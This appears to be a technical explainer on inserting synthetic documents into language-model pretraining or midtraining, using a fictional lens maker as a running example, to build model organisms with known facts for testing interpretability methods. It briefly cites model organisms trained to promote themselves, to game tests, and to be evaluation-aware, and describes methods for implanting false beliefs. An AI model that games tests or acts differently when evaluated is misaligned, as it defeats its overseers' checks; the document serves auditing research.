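# Inserting Synthetic Content During Pretraining Instead of After It

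## What does it mean to insert content during pretraining?

Inserting content during pretraining means adding documents made by the experimenter to the text a language model first learns from, so that some fact or behaviour in the resulting model has a known source. Researchers do this mainly to test interpretability methods, which use a network's internals to work out what it represents and why it produces a given output. More commonly, researchers build such test cases by training a finished model a little further on invented documents. The documents and the training objective can be identical in both cases, but the amount of training before and after the documents differs.

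### The parts of a training run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss for the token that did come next, −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is close to zero if the model gave that token a probability near one and grows as the probability shrinks. In each training step, the program averages the loss over a batch of text and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a batch held about four million tokens. The program joined all documents end to end with a marker between them and cut the stream into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one sequence could hold the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling. An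 inserted document goes into this stream like any other, and the loss doesn't depend on whether its text is true.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the optimizer for OLMo, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares. These averages make up the optimizer state. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used a setting in which each step keeps nine tenths of the old momentum. A batch therefore continues to affect the weights in later steps, and after 50 steps its contribution to the momentum has fallen to about half a percent of its initial size (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

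The size of a step also depends on the learning rate, which follows a schedule over the whole run. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) raised the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model over 2,000 steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. OLMo-core, Ai2's training software, requires the total number of steps in advance because such a curve needs a known end point. The team later stretched the second half of the schedule when it decided to train for 5.93 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The learning rate applied to the same document can therefore be ten times higher or lower depending on where the document falls in the run.

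A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run at some step. It may contain only the weights, which are enough to use the model, or it may be a full training checkpoint, which also holds the optimizer state and a record of how far the program has read into the corpus. With a full checkpoint and the original data, a researcher can continue almost as if the run had never stopped. With only the weights, the optimizer starts with empty averages and the researcher has to choose a new learning rate. Both ways of resuming count as continued pretraining, but a change in the model right after a weights-only restart may come from the restart itself.

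Modern runs come in stages. For Olmo 3 7B, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* gives these:

| Stage | Tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | Mostly natural text: web pages, academic PDFs, code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% reasoning traces, 6% instructions, 5% PDFs |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 66% midtraining data, 34% PDFs |
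| Post-training | – | Example conversations, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers |

The first three stages share the next-token objective and produce the base checkpoint, meaning the weights before any post-training. Post-training turns the base checkpoint into an assistant. The boundary is less clear than the table suggests, because Ettinger and colleagues include instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A base checkpoint of this generation has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text.

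### One invented company, four entry points

Suppose an experimenter has 40,000 documents that mention Quillmere Optics, a fictional maker of lighthouse lenses founded in 1974 in the town of Dunholt, which is also fictional. Each document is about 500 tokens long, so the corpus totals 20 million tokens. That is the standard corpus size in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), whose experiments include false facts about cake baking and Roman concrete.

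To insert content **from the first token**, the experimenter shuffles the documents into the pretraining corpus and starts from random weights. In a run the size of Olmo 3 7B, the documents would make up about one token in 300,000, and a Quillmere document would appear about every 35 steps for more than 1.4 million steps. The earliest ones appear before the model can produce a grammatical sentence. Midtraining, long-context extension and post-training all follow. This method most closely imitates how a model learns facts about a real company. It is also the hardest to revise, because rewording the documents means restarting the whole run.

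An experimenter can resume pretraining from an intermediate checkpoint and insert the documents then. The model is already fluent and has a good deal of knowledge, and the experimenter then runs as much of the remaining pretraining as their compute allows. Chang and colleagues took OLMo checkpoints from about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens into the run, restored the optimizer and scheduler states, and continued training on the original corpus. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with a passage about something fictional, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" on Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, others in a new paraphrase each time, and others only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued.

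Overwriting has a practical advantage over adding. Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers*, a guide to OLMo-core, warns that restoring the trainer's state, including its place in the data, makes sense only when the run resumes on the same dataset. If new text replaces old text within existing batches, every later batch stays where it was. Chang and colleagues measured the effect over about 2,000 steps of pretraining, so their results apply to a base model partway through training and don't show what an assistant would do with the same fact.

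**In midtraining**, the experimenter leaves the main corpus alone and mixes the documents into the next 100 billion tokens, where they make up one token in 5,000. The model trains on them after all of pretraining and before the rest of midtraining, the long-context stage and a complete post-training run. A simpler version is to train a pretrained-only checkpoint on the synthetic documents, then post-train as usual. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) regard this as a close approximation to insertion in pretraining.

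Developers already branch at this point as normal practice. According to its *OLMo* repository, Ai2 ran the second stage of OLMo 2 7B three times from the same checkpoint, each time with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights. An experimenter who copies that recipe would have to put Quillmere into all three branches, or the averaging would dilute it. Olmo 3 7B has no such merging step, so it is easier to work with.

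The experimenter can also insert the documents into a finished model by training the assistant on them with the next-token objective, as if they were more pretraining text. No further training is needed, and the resulting model is the one tested. Unlike the earlier entry points, which insert the Quillmere documents before post-training, this one uses them to change weights that post-training has already shaped.

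### Why a known cause is useful

Suppose an interpretability method indicates that an ordinary model has a hidden preference for one supplier over another. Researchers have no known answer to check this result against. The preference may be real, or the method may produce such results for any model. Even if the preference is real, nobody can identify which documents in several trillion tokens of training data caused it.

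The experimenter knows what the Quillmere documents claim, which documents they are and when the model saw them, so they can check a method's results. A method that aims to recover a model's knowledge should find Dunholt and 1974, and one that traces outputs to training data should point to the 40,000 documents. Checking for false alarms is just as important and requires a model that never saw the documents. The cleanest comparison comes from twin runs, which are identical except that only one includes the inserted text. A method fails if it finds Quillmere in the model trained without that text.

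The same logic applies to behaviour. A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known trait so that they can test methods for finding or removing it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. Nutter and colleagues, for example, worked with models trained to promote themselves or to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers can then score an interpretability method by how well its users recover the trait.

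All of this assumes that the organism resembles deployed models closely enough for the findings to carry over, an assumption that *How to train your model organism* (2026) makes explicit. The paper argues that builders have mostly optimised for the presence of the target behaviour and neglected the organism's general chat ability and knowledge. If these are damaged, the results may not generalise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) goes further, stating in its subtitle that the interpretability of such models "strongly depends on training methodology". If that is right, the stage at which content is inserted affects the test results. A method might score well because late, narrow training leaves a conspicuous trace in the network, and then fail on a trait that a model picked up from its corpus in the ordinary way.

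### Why the finished model became the usual place

The common technique is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is next-token training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a current version of the pipeline. It begins with a "universe context", a description of a fictional world in which the claim holds, and a list of 11 key facts drawn from it. A language model proposes 75 document types for each key fact and 40 ideas for each type, then writes one to ten documents for each idea. For Quillmere, a key fact might be the founding in Dunholt, a document type might be a local newspaper article, and an idea might be an obituary of the first lens grinder. These settings allow for 33,000 ideas and at least as many documents. The documents are varied so that the model is trained on the claim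 in many contexts instead of memorising one wording.

SDF documents can be added at different stages of training. Nutter and colleagues call mixing them into pretraining or midtraining the "faithful" way to apply SDF, but explain why most people don't do it. An experimenter can judge the effect only after post-training, so each change to the documents requires another complete round of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Few groups outside the large developers have a pipeline that can reproduce a commercial assistant's post-training. Most researchers instead apply SDF to the finished model, accepting some damage to it, because this takes one fine-tuning run, after which they can check the result, fix the documents and try again.

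### What outsiders need, and what OLMo gives them

For many models, outsiders can insert content only into the finished model because the developer publishes only the final weights. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no published base checkpoint, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so nobody outside its developer can insert documents before its post-training. Inserting content during midtraining requires a base checkpoint and a post-training recipe with its data. Resuming a pretraining run partway through requires an intermediate checkpoint, its optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule and the corpus in its original order.

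The first OLMo supplied that last set in 2024. Ai2 published more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, one per 1,000 steps, and enough information to reconstruct every batch, including a data-order file and a tool for looking up the tokens the model saw at a given step. Chang and colleagues chose OLMo because its checkpoints, optimizer states and batch sequences were public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed with thousands of checkpoints and a separate data mix for late in the run, which gave outsiders a midtraining stage to work with.

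Olmo 3, from late 2025, opened up the rest of the sequence, which Ai2 calls the "model flow" in its *Olmo 3* announcement. Ai2 argues there that many worthwhile changes to a model have to be made well before the last stage. Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints, the tokens used in each base stage, the training code and the post-training datasets, along with smaller samples of 150 billion pretraining and 10 billion midtraining tokens for people with less compute. An experimenter can select the checkpoint from step 10,000 of pretraining by name, or add Quillmere to the midtraining mix and then run Ai2's own post-training on the result. The model card's instructions load only a checkpoint's weights into the Hugging Face library, so anyone who wants to resume training exactly should first check whether the optimizer state for that step is also available.

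Other open runs have since appeared. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported in September 2026 on K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters with data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five base models between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's suggested uses for the checkpoints include resuming a training run and branching off to try a different recipe. Inserting documents amounts to the second of these.

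So people outside the large developers can use the earlier entry points, and whether they should depends on two questions. The first is whether the model stores the content more naturally. A model that learned about Quillmere from documents mixed into trillions of tokens of ordinary text might store those facts the way it stores facts about a real lens maker, with the same links to other knowledge and no distinctive trace in the weights. Or the earlier timing might make no difference that an interpretability method could detect. The second question is how much compute the experiment takes and how much control the experimenter loses, since every later stage of training can weaken or alter what the model learned from the documents.

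## How are documents put into a training run?

To put documents about Quillmere Optics into a training run, an experimenter writes them, checks that the corpus doesn't already contain them, decides how often and how far apart they should appear, and replaces some of the scheduled text with them before starting or resuming the run. The procedure is much the same at any point before post-training. However, the most detailed evidence on how to write the documents comes from experiments on finished models, so some of it may not apply earlier in training.

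### Writing the documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much the same SDF pipeline as above, with a final step in which a language model criticised and revised each document. Their universe contexts run to several paragraphs, partly because a false claim has consequences that separate documents might work out differently. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, one document might change the length of the Earth's year while another left it at 365 days. The context specifies such details in advance. A context for Quillmere would name the founder, list the lighthouses that bought its lenses and say which coast Dunholt is on.

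To find out what revision should focus on, Slocum and colleagues started with a set of poor documents. Some contradicted the universe context, some supported the claim only vaguely, and some had placeholders instead of names. Claude, Anthropic's language model, revised the set several times, each time targeting a different fault. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly both made the trained model much more likely to answer in line with the claim. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. A second round of revision left the results unchanged or slightly worse.

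Documents worked about equally well whether they credited the claim to famous institutions, plausible invented ones or nobody in particular. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, and Slocum and colleagues could not say which change was responsible.

Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to write them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget after learning a false baking temperature. An experimenter who only asks the model when Quillmere was founded would miss this difference. Plain expository text also did worse than documents with a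 setting and a format, even when the number of tokens was the same.

These results concern whether a model adopts a claim, but with a model organism, nobody should be able to find the inserted content by a trick either. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text does. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. An auditor could find the claim this way without any interpretability method. Leftover placeholders could presumably give content away too, so the finding on realism is a weak reason to skip the clean-up.

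Most of these experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. Slocum and colleagues trained it with low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that change during training while the original weights stay fixed. A model early in pretraining has learned little that a document could contradict, so the ranking of these factors might differ at that stage.

### Fictional facts made for experiments

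Researchers can also use existing sets of invented facts. For *Fictional Knowledge*, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, modelled on Wikipedia. They told it to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to use as few pronouns as possible. The prose is stiff, but a researcher can cut the last phrase off a sentence and measure the probability the model being trained gives to the missing words. Each passage comes with 15 such probes. Five repeat a sentence from the passage, five paraphrase one, and five require the model to combine information from several sentences.

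Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wanted the text in *FictionalQA* to be closer to an ordinary web crawl, and objected that *Fictional Knowledge* leans heavily on futuristic themes such as interstellar travel. GPT-4o first writes a short premise around a year and some unusual words, which the prompt supplies for variety. It expands the premise into a sheet of people, places and other details, uses the sheet to write documents in five styles, then writes questions about each document. The same model tries to answer each question with and without the document, and the multiple-choice tests use only the questions it failed without the document.

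The third set is part of Hubble, a suite of models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained with and without inserted text to study memorisation. The set's invented biographies follow a fixed template that includes a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and identifier. A program draws the nationality and occupation from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, then picks a name, birthplace and university that match the nationality.

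| Dataset | Form of the documents | Example of an invented fact | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fictional Knowledge* | Encyclopedia-style passages | A government of Mars signed the Mars–Ganymede Pact | Complete a sentence with its last phrase missing |
| *FictionalQA* | News articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents, blog posts | The first pilot test of the Ring of Silence Protocol took place at Lake Ypsilon | Answer a trivia-style question |
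| Hubble biographies | Template sentences | Dora Sloan, a competitive diver, was born in Phoenix on May 15, 1968 | Choose or write a missing detail |

The template makes it easy to test one detail at a time. A random identifier is better evidence that a model learned from the biographies than a nationality is, because a model can't guess the identifier but can often guess a nationality from a name. The Hubble models trained without the biographies guessed nationalities with some success.

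Guessing caused a bigger problem in *FictionalQA*. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and held back the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 31.9% to 45.3% for the training events and almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, for events the model had never seen. Some of this gain came from flaws in the questions. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an answer option in almost a third of them, and the model learned to rank it lower. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned what this kind of fiction is like, and that learning particular facts accounts for at most a small part of the gain. An experimenter should therefore invent a second company along with Quillmere, leave it out of the training data, and test the model on both. Otherwise, a rise in accuracy on Quillmere questions is weak evidence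 that the model learned anything about Quillmere.

### Checking the corpus

If a corpus already contains an inserted text, the experimenter's count of its appearances will be too low. This matters most for real texts. Hubble inserts invented biographies, but also passages from old books, court cases and benchmark questions, any of which could already be on the web.

Wei and colleagues searched their corpus with Infini-gram, an index that quickly finds exact matches of any length. For insertions of 11 to 40 tokens, they searched for the whole text. For longer insertions, they searched for overlapping stretches half the insertion's length, each starting a quarter-length after the last. A 500-token Quillmere obituary would give three stretches of 250 tokens, and a match for any of them would count as a copy. They removed the matching documents from the corpus. Very short insertions, mostly benchmark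 questions, would have matched too many documents, so they dropped those insertions and left the corpus unchanged.

They removed 7,540 documents this way, less than 0.002% of the corpus. They did this before training any models, so the models without insertions weren't trained on those documents either. As a second precaution, they took some of their passages from Wikipedia articles written after the corpus's cutoff date.

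Exact matching misses paraphrases, but this hardly matters for a wholly invented company, and searching the corpus for the names "Quillmere" and "Dunholt" would be a sensible check. The blind questions in *FictionalQA* show only that GPT-4o could not guess the answer, which is weaker evidence than a search of the corpus.

Inserting a false claim about the real world creates a conflict with the rest of the corpus that decontamination doesn't resolve. If the inserted documents give 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, the corpus will still contain many recipes that give 350°F. The experimenter can remove those recipes, which changes the corpus in a second way, or leave them in, and the model then trains on both versions for the rest of the run. Wholly invented subjects avoid this choice, which is a good reason to prefer them for a first experiment.

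### Choosing the dose and spacing

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using only some of these levels for the smaller datasets. The texts with zero copies are the comparison group. About a tenth as many texts received 256 copies as received one, but going by the approximate ratios in the paper, the texts with 256 copies account for about half of everything inserted.

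The insertions come to 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 training sequences, or about 98 tokens each. Wei and colleagues used the same insertions in runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so the dose per text stayed the same while its share of the training data fell to a fifth:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens inserted | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Share of sequences with an insertion | 1.67% | 0.34% |
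| Insertions per batch of 1,024 sequences | 17 | 3.4 |
| Average gap between copies, text with 256 copies | 188 steps | 932 steps |
| Average gap between copies, text with 4 copies | 12,000 steps | about 60,000 steps |

The first row is 79.9 million divided by the size of the run. The last two rows are the length of the run, 48,000 or 238,500 steps, divided by the number of copies. The share of sequences is about twenty times the share of tokens because an average insertion fills only a twentieth of a 2,048-token sequence.

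The total share of inserted text in the training data mainly indicates how much the insertions disturb the rest of training. Wei and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which performance could drop considerably once repeated data made up more than 3% of the corpus. Their own insertions make up a far smaller share, and they found no loss of general ability in the models trained on them. The total share is a poor guide to whether a model will learn any one item. In the longer training run, 256 copies of a 98-token biography make up about 0.000005% of the tokens, yet the 8-billion-parameter model could pick the right email address for 86% of the most repeated biographies.

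Chang and colleagues spaced the copies at a fixed interval instead of placing them at random. The interval was 100 steps, or about 420 million tokens in their setup. This gave the momentum from one exposure time to fade before the next, so they could measure each exposure's effect separately. Random placement is closer to how a fact appears in real text, but the varying gaps between copies make single exposures harder to compare.

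Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted invented documents at a constant rate, making up 5% of the samples in an average batch. At a constant rate, smaller datasets are repeated more often because they run out sooner. They also tried 50% and 100%, but the models then seemed to memorise the text word for word without ever generalising from it.

When documents vary, the model trains on a fact many more times than on any single text. If each of the 40,000 Quillmere documents appears once and half of them give the founding date, 1974, the model trains on that date 20,000 times. In their SDF experiments, Slocum and colleagues found that models usually started to answer in line with a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and that more documents helped with implausible claims. With the number of training steps held constant, repeating a smaller set of documents worked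 about as well as using a larger set for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%.

Quillmere makes up 0.02% of the midtraining data, close to the inserted share in Hubble's longer run, but only about 0.0003% of a full Olmo 3 pretraining run. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider it an open question whether documents like theirs would have any visible effect at 0.0005% or below. An experimenter who can do only one full pretraining run would do well to generate more documents or repeat the ones they have.

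### Splicing the documents in

A training program reads the corpus as long files of token numbers, so the experimenter first converts each document with the same tokenizer as the rest of the corpus. Wei and colleagues then inserted a document as follows:

1. Pick a training sequence at random from the run without insertions.
2. Pick one of the gaps between two documents.
3. Put the new document into the gap, with an end marker on each side.
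4. Cut the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the new document.

Inserting the Quillmere obituary between the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling removes about 500 tokens of ordinary text from that sequence. No sequence receives more than one insertion. An inserted document looks like any other, except that it is never split, whereas the program often splits ordinary documents across two sequences.

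Chang and colleagues used a simpler method. They loaded the batch that OLMo would have seen at a given step, put the passage at the front of a row and cut the same number of tokens from the row's end. The batch kept its normal size of 2,048 rows. Because the passage always comes first in its row, the model predicts it with no unrelated text before it, while a Hubble insertion usually follows part of another document. The fixed position helps when measuring how one exposure changes a probability because it removes a source of variation, but Hubble's random gaps are safer for a model organism that should resemble an ordinarily trained model.

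The two methods also edit the data in different places. Wei and colleagues changed the token files themselves, which leaves an exact record of what the model trained on. They later combined their scripts into TokenSmith, a tool that can search, display, sample, edit and export the data for training programs based on Megatron, a widely used training library. These programs include GPT-NeoX, which was used to train the Hubble models. Chang and colleagues modified batches of the original corpus one at a time. Their published code is the more natural starting point for resuming an OLMo run.

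### Mixing in ordinary text

When an experimenter overwrites small parts of a corpus, nearly all the text around the inserted documents is ordinary pretraining text. In a separate run on the inserted documents, the experimenter has to mix in ordinary text, which is called replay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained base checkpoints of Llama and Gemma models with 19 samples of web text for each invented one. Slocum and colleagues used one web document for each synthetic document.

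The main purpose in the second case was to make the inserted claim less conspicuous. Models trained on synthetic documents alone brought up the claim in answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, might mention the drug when someone asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Nearly every training document concerned the same subject, so a general tendency to write about it lowered the loss, and adding web text makes that tendency less useful.

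Replay works best with text from the model's own corpus, which is possible only with open runs. Slocum and colleagues used C4, a public web corpus, for a Llama model, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a sample of OLMo's corpus for Llama and Gemma. Both were substitutes, because Meta and Google have not published the training data for those models. Training on a substitute can itself shift a model, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues tracked the loss on web text and on answers to questions about real facts.

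Slocum and colleagues also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and left its tokens out of the loss. The model therefore never learns to write the tag, but it sees the tag before it predicts the document. It can learn that text after the tag is about the false claim, without becoming more likely to raise the subject elsewhere. Combining the tag with web text worked better than web text alone and almost eliminated the model's ability to say which claim it had recently been trained on. When they included the tag in the loss, the model adopted the claim less fully. Even with the tag, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

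A tag, meaning a string that appears only on the inserted documents, is less useful in pretraining or midtraining. Training on the surrounding corpus already removes most of the model's tendency to write about Quillmere all the time, and the tag is an artificial feature that an interpretability method might detect instead of the documents' content. Neither Wei et al. nor Chang et al. used one.

### Starting or resuming the run

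For a run from random weights, the experimenter only has to give the edited corpus to the training program. Resuming from a checkpoint takes more care. Chang and colleagues continued the learning-rate schedule from each checkpoint, so the rate for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model began at 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ from the early checkpoint and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ from the late one. They inserted passages over the first 1,000 steps, then trained for another 1,500 steps on a part of the corpus that had not been used to train any of the checkpoints.

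In a side experiment, Chang and colleagues reduced the batch to 128 rows and started the optimizer from scratch. Training was unstable for the first steps. Passages that appeared only once, right at the start, seemed to have an unusually small effect, which they attribute to the instability. An experimenter who has a checkpoint's weights but not its optimizer state should therefore train on ordinary text for a while before inserting anything. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who also worked from published weights, waited 50 steps.

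## How do twin runs show what the inserted documents caused?

Quillmere Optics is fictional, so a model that says the company was founded in Dunholt almost certainly learned this from the inserted documents. Most effects are harder to attribute. A model that has never seen the Quillmere obituary will still predict many of its words correctly, because obituaries resemble each other. The effect of inserting the obituary is the improvement over that baseline. Measuring it requires a model trained without the obituary, or a good substitute for one.

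### The effect of a single document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the improvement for a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a training set drawn at random from a larger pool of documents, A is the training procedure, and A(S) is the model it produces. M is a score for how well that model does on x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is an average over the random training sets and the randomness in training, such as the starting weights.

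Suppose an experimenter trains eight models on random selections of documents, and four of the selections include the obituary. Those four models predict 58%, 66%, 61% and 55% of its tokens correctly. The other four predict 36%, 29%, 35% and 32%. The averages are 60% and 33%, so the counterfactual memorization is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. The 60% alone would overstate the obituary's effect, because it includes tokens that the models could predict from the general English they learned from other documents.

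With only one model of each kind, the estimate could have been anything from 0.19 to 0.37. Zhang and colleagues considered a single pair of runs too noisy to measure one document's effect, so for each of three text collections they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to measure every document's effect. Two separate groups of around 96 models each gave similar rankings of the documents. These models had 112 million parameters, and repeating Olmo 3's pretraining 400 times would be impractical.

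Under this definition, a document with near-copies elsewhere in the pool scores low, because a model trained without it can still learn the same text from the copies. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-copies in a news collection, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Templated reports on stock options scored only about 0.04. By the same logic, any one of the 40,000 Quillmere documents would score close to zero, even if the model had learned the company's history perfectly. The experimenter therefore has to treat an SDF-style corpus as a single item and insert or omit all of it.

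Experimenters usually also want to know how the documents affect other text, such as the answer to a question about Dunholt. Zhang and colleagues measured this with counterfactual influence, which is the same difference measured on another text x′. One news agency report raised accuracy on a nearly identical copy by 0.378, while the influence between two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game was 0.067. These small models mostly transferred information between texts that shared long stretches of wording. Zhang and colleagues expected larger models to show more influence between texts that share only their meaning.

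### Comparing twins and comparing items

Twin runs use two training sets instead of hundreds of random ones. Two are enough because the experimenter inserts many items, often repeatedly, and averages the results instead of trying to measure one document's effect.

If researchers also assign the doses at random, they can make a different comparison using only the model with the insertions. Hubble's doses, from 0 to 256 copies, are random, so apart from chance differences, the texts with zero copies differ from the others only in dose. The model's average score on the zero-copy texts estimates how it would have done on the inserted texts if it had never seen them.

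Wei and colleagues call a model without insertions "standard" and one with insertions "perturbed". Imagine they ask both models to pick the right email address for people in the invented biographies, with these results:

| | Biographies inserted 0 times | Biographies inserted 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10% | 12% |
| Perturbed model | 15% | 60% |

Comparing the twins on the inserted biographies gives 60 − 12 = 48 points. Comparing the two groups within the perturbed model gives 60 − 15 = 45 points. The results differ because each comparison includes something the other leaves out.

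The twin comparison includes spillover. In this example, the perturbed model scores 5 points higher than the standard model on biographies neither saw, perhaps because it has learned how the template works. The within-model comparison subtracts this gain, since both groups of biographies benefit from it, but it still includes any chance difference in difficulty between the groups. The standard model saw neither group but scores 2 points higher on the inserted biographies, so those must be slightly easier. Removing both the spillover and this difference leaves (60 − 15) − (12 − 10) = 43 points for the effect of the 16 copies themselves, assuming that spillover helps both groups equally.

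Seed noise, the variation between runs that make different random choices, mainly affects the twin comparison. If one run produces a slightly better model by chance, all of its scores rise together. Training more runs would reduce this noise, but testing more items would not. In the within-model comparison, most of this shared difference cancels out. The remaining noise comes from how items were assigned to groups, and it shrinks as the groups grow. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 items each at zero copies and one copy. With 1,000 items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points. But the result still describes one training run, and a run with another seed might respond somewhat differently to the same dose.

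Experimenters can further reduce the differences between groups by balancing them before training. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) first scored book excerpts with a model that had never trained on the books. They then formed 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts that were equally predictable on average, and assigned each group between 1 and 128 exposures. Their two main runs used the same texts but different training objectives, so the twin comparison measured the effect of the objective. The model trained only to predict text from left to right had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing each of 3,279 test passages of 32 tokens. The model that was also trained to fill in gaps had at least that chance for 2,230 passages.

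Twin runs can share a seed, which removes the most obvious sources of noise. They still diverge after the first insertion, because every later weight update starts from slightly different weights. Replacing a few documents with any other text would also make them diverge. A third run with extra ordinary text in place of the inserted documents would show how much of the difference between the twins comes from this effect, but it would require the compute for another run.

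### Hubble's eight core runs

Hubble has eight training runs, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), corpus length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and the presence or absence of insertions. Wei and colleagues could therefore compare each perturbed model with a standard twin of the same size and corpus length, and then check whether the effect of the insertions changes with either.

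The standard twins matter because larger models and longer runs improve scores on their own. The 8-billion-parameter standard model answered 28.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, after 100 billion tokens, and 53.9% after 500 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model was still near the guessing rate after 500 billion tokens, at 25.7%. MMLU questions were among the inserted texts, so without the standard models, a reader could easily mistake the larger model's general knowledge for memorised answers.

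The main result, which Wei and colleagues call dilution, is that the model trained on 500 billion tokens had memorised less than the model trained on 100 billion when both had seen the same number of copies. This held on nearly every test and for every kind of text. After 100 billion tokens, the larger model could almost always supply a missing personal detail if a biography had appeared 16 times and the prompt contained the rest of it. The longer run required more copies to reach the same level.

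Dilution is the combined effect of several changes. In the longer run, the copies make up a smaller share of the data and are further apart, the model trains on more unrelated text after the last copy, and the learning-rate schedule is stretched. The eight runs can't separate the effects of these changes, but they do show that a dose that worked in a short trial run may be too small for the full one.

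Model size has the opposite effect. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter models at the same dose, and their memorisation became measurable after fewer copies. Wei and colleagues also trained two 1-billion-parameter models with 8 and 32 layers instead of 16, adjusting the width to keep the total size about the same. The deeper model memorised slightly more and the shallower one slightly less.

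The apparent size of an effect depends on the score used for M. For Wikipedia passages in the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies were enough to clearly change the loss, but differences in word-for-word recitation only started to appear at 16 copies. The form of the question also matters. The models could pick out a person's random identifier from a list and could write it when given the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, they wrote a generic sentence.

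Each invented chat log belonged to a username and implied the speaker's personal traits without listing them. Given a username, the models chose among ten sets of traits at close to the 10% rate expected from guessing. But when the test was reversed and the model had to pick the username from the traits, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, again compared with 10% for guessing. Equal scores between twins on one test are therefore weak evidence that the model stored nothing. An interpretability method might correctly find information that the experimenter's questions failed to bring out.

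### Do the insertions disturb one another?

Hubble contains passages for studying copyright, biographies and chats for studying privacy, and benchmark questions for studying test contamination. If training on one kind of text changed how well a model memorised another, the perturbed model would give misleading results about both. Wei and colleagues therefore trained three more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, each with only one of these kinds of text inserted. Each model did about as well on the matching tests as the model trained on all three.

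This rules out large disturbances between very different kinds of text at that size. It doesn't cover texts of the same kind, where the standard twins revealed some clear cases of spillover. These are the results for examples that the perturbed models never saw:

| Inserted texts | Perturbed model compared with its standard twin, on examples with zero copies |
|---|---|
| Invented biographies | Assigns them a higher probability |
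| PopQA, factual questions | Slightly more accurate |
| WinoGrande, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Less accurate |
| ELLie, sentences with words left out | More than 50% accurate, against almost 0% |

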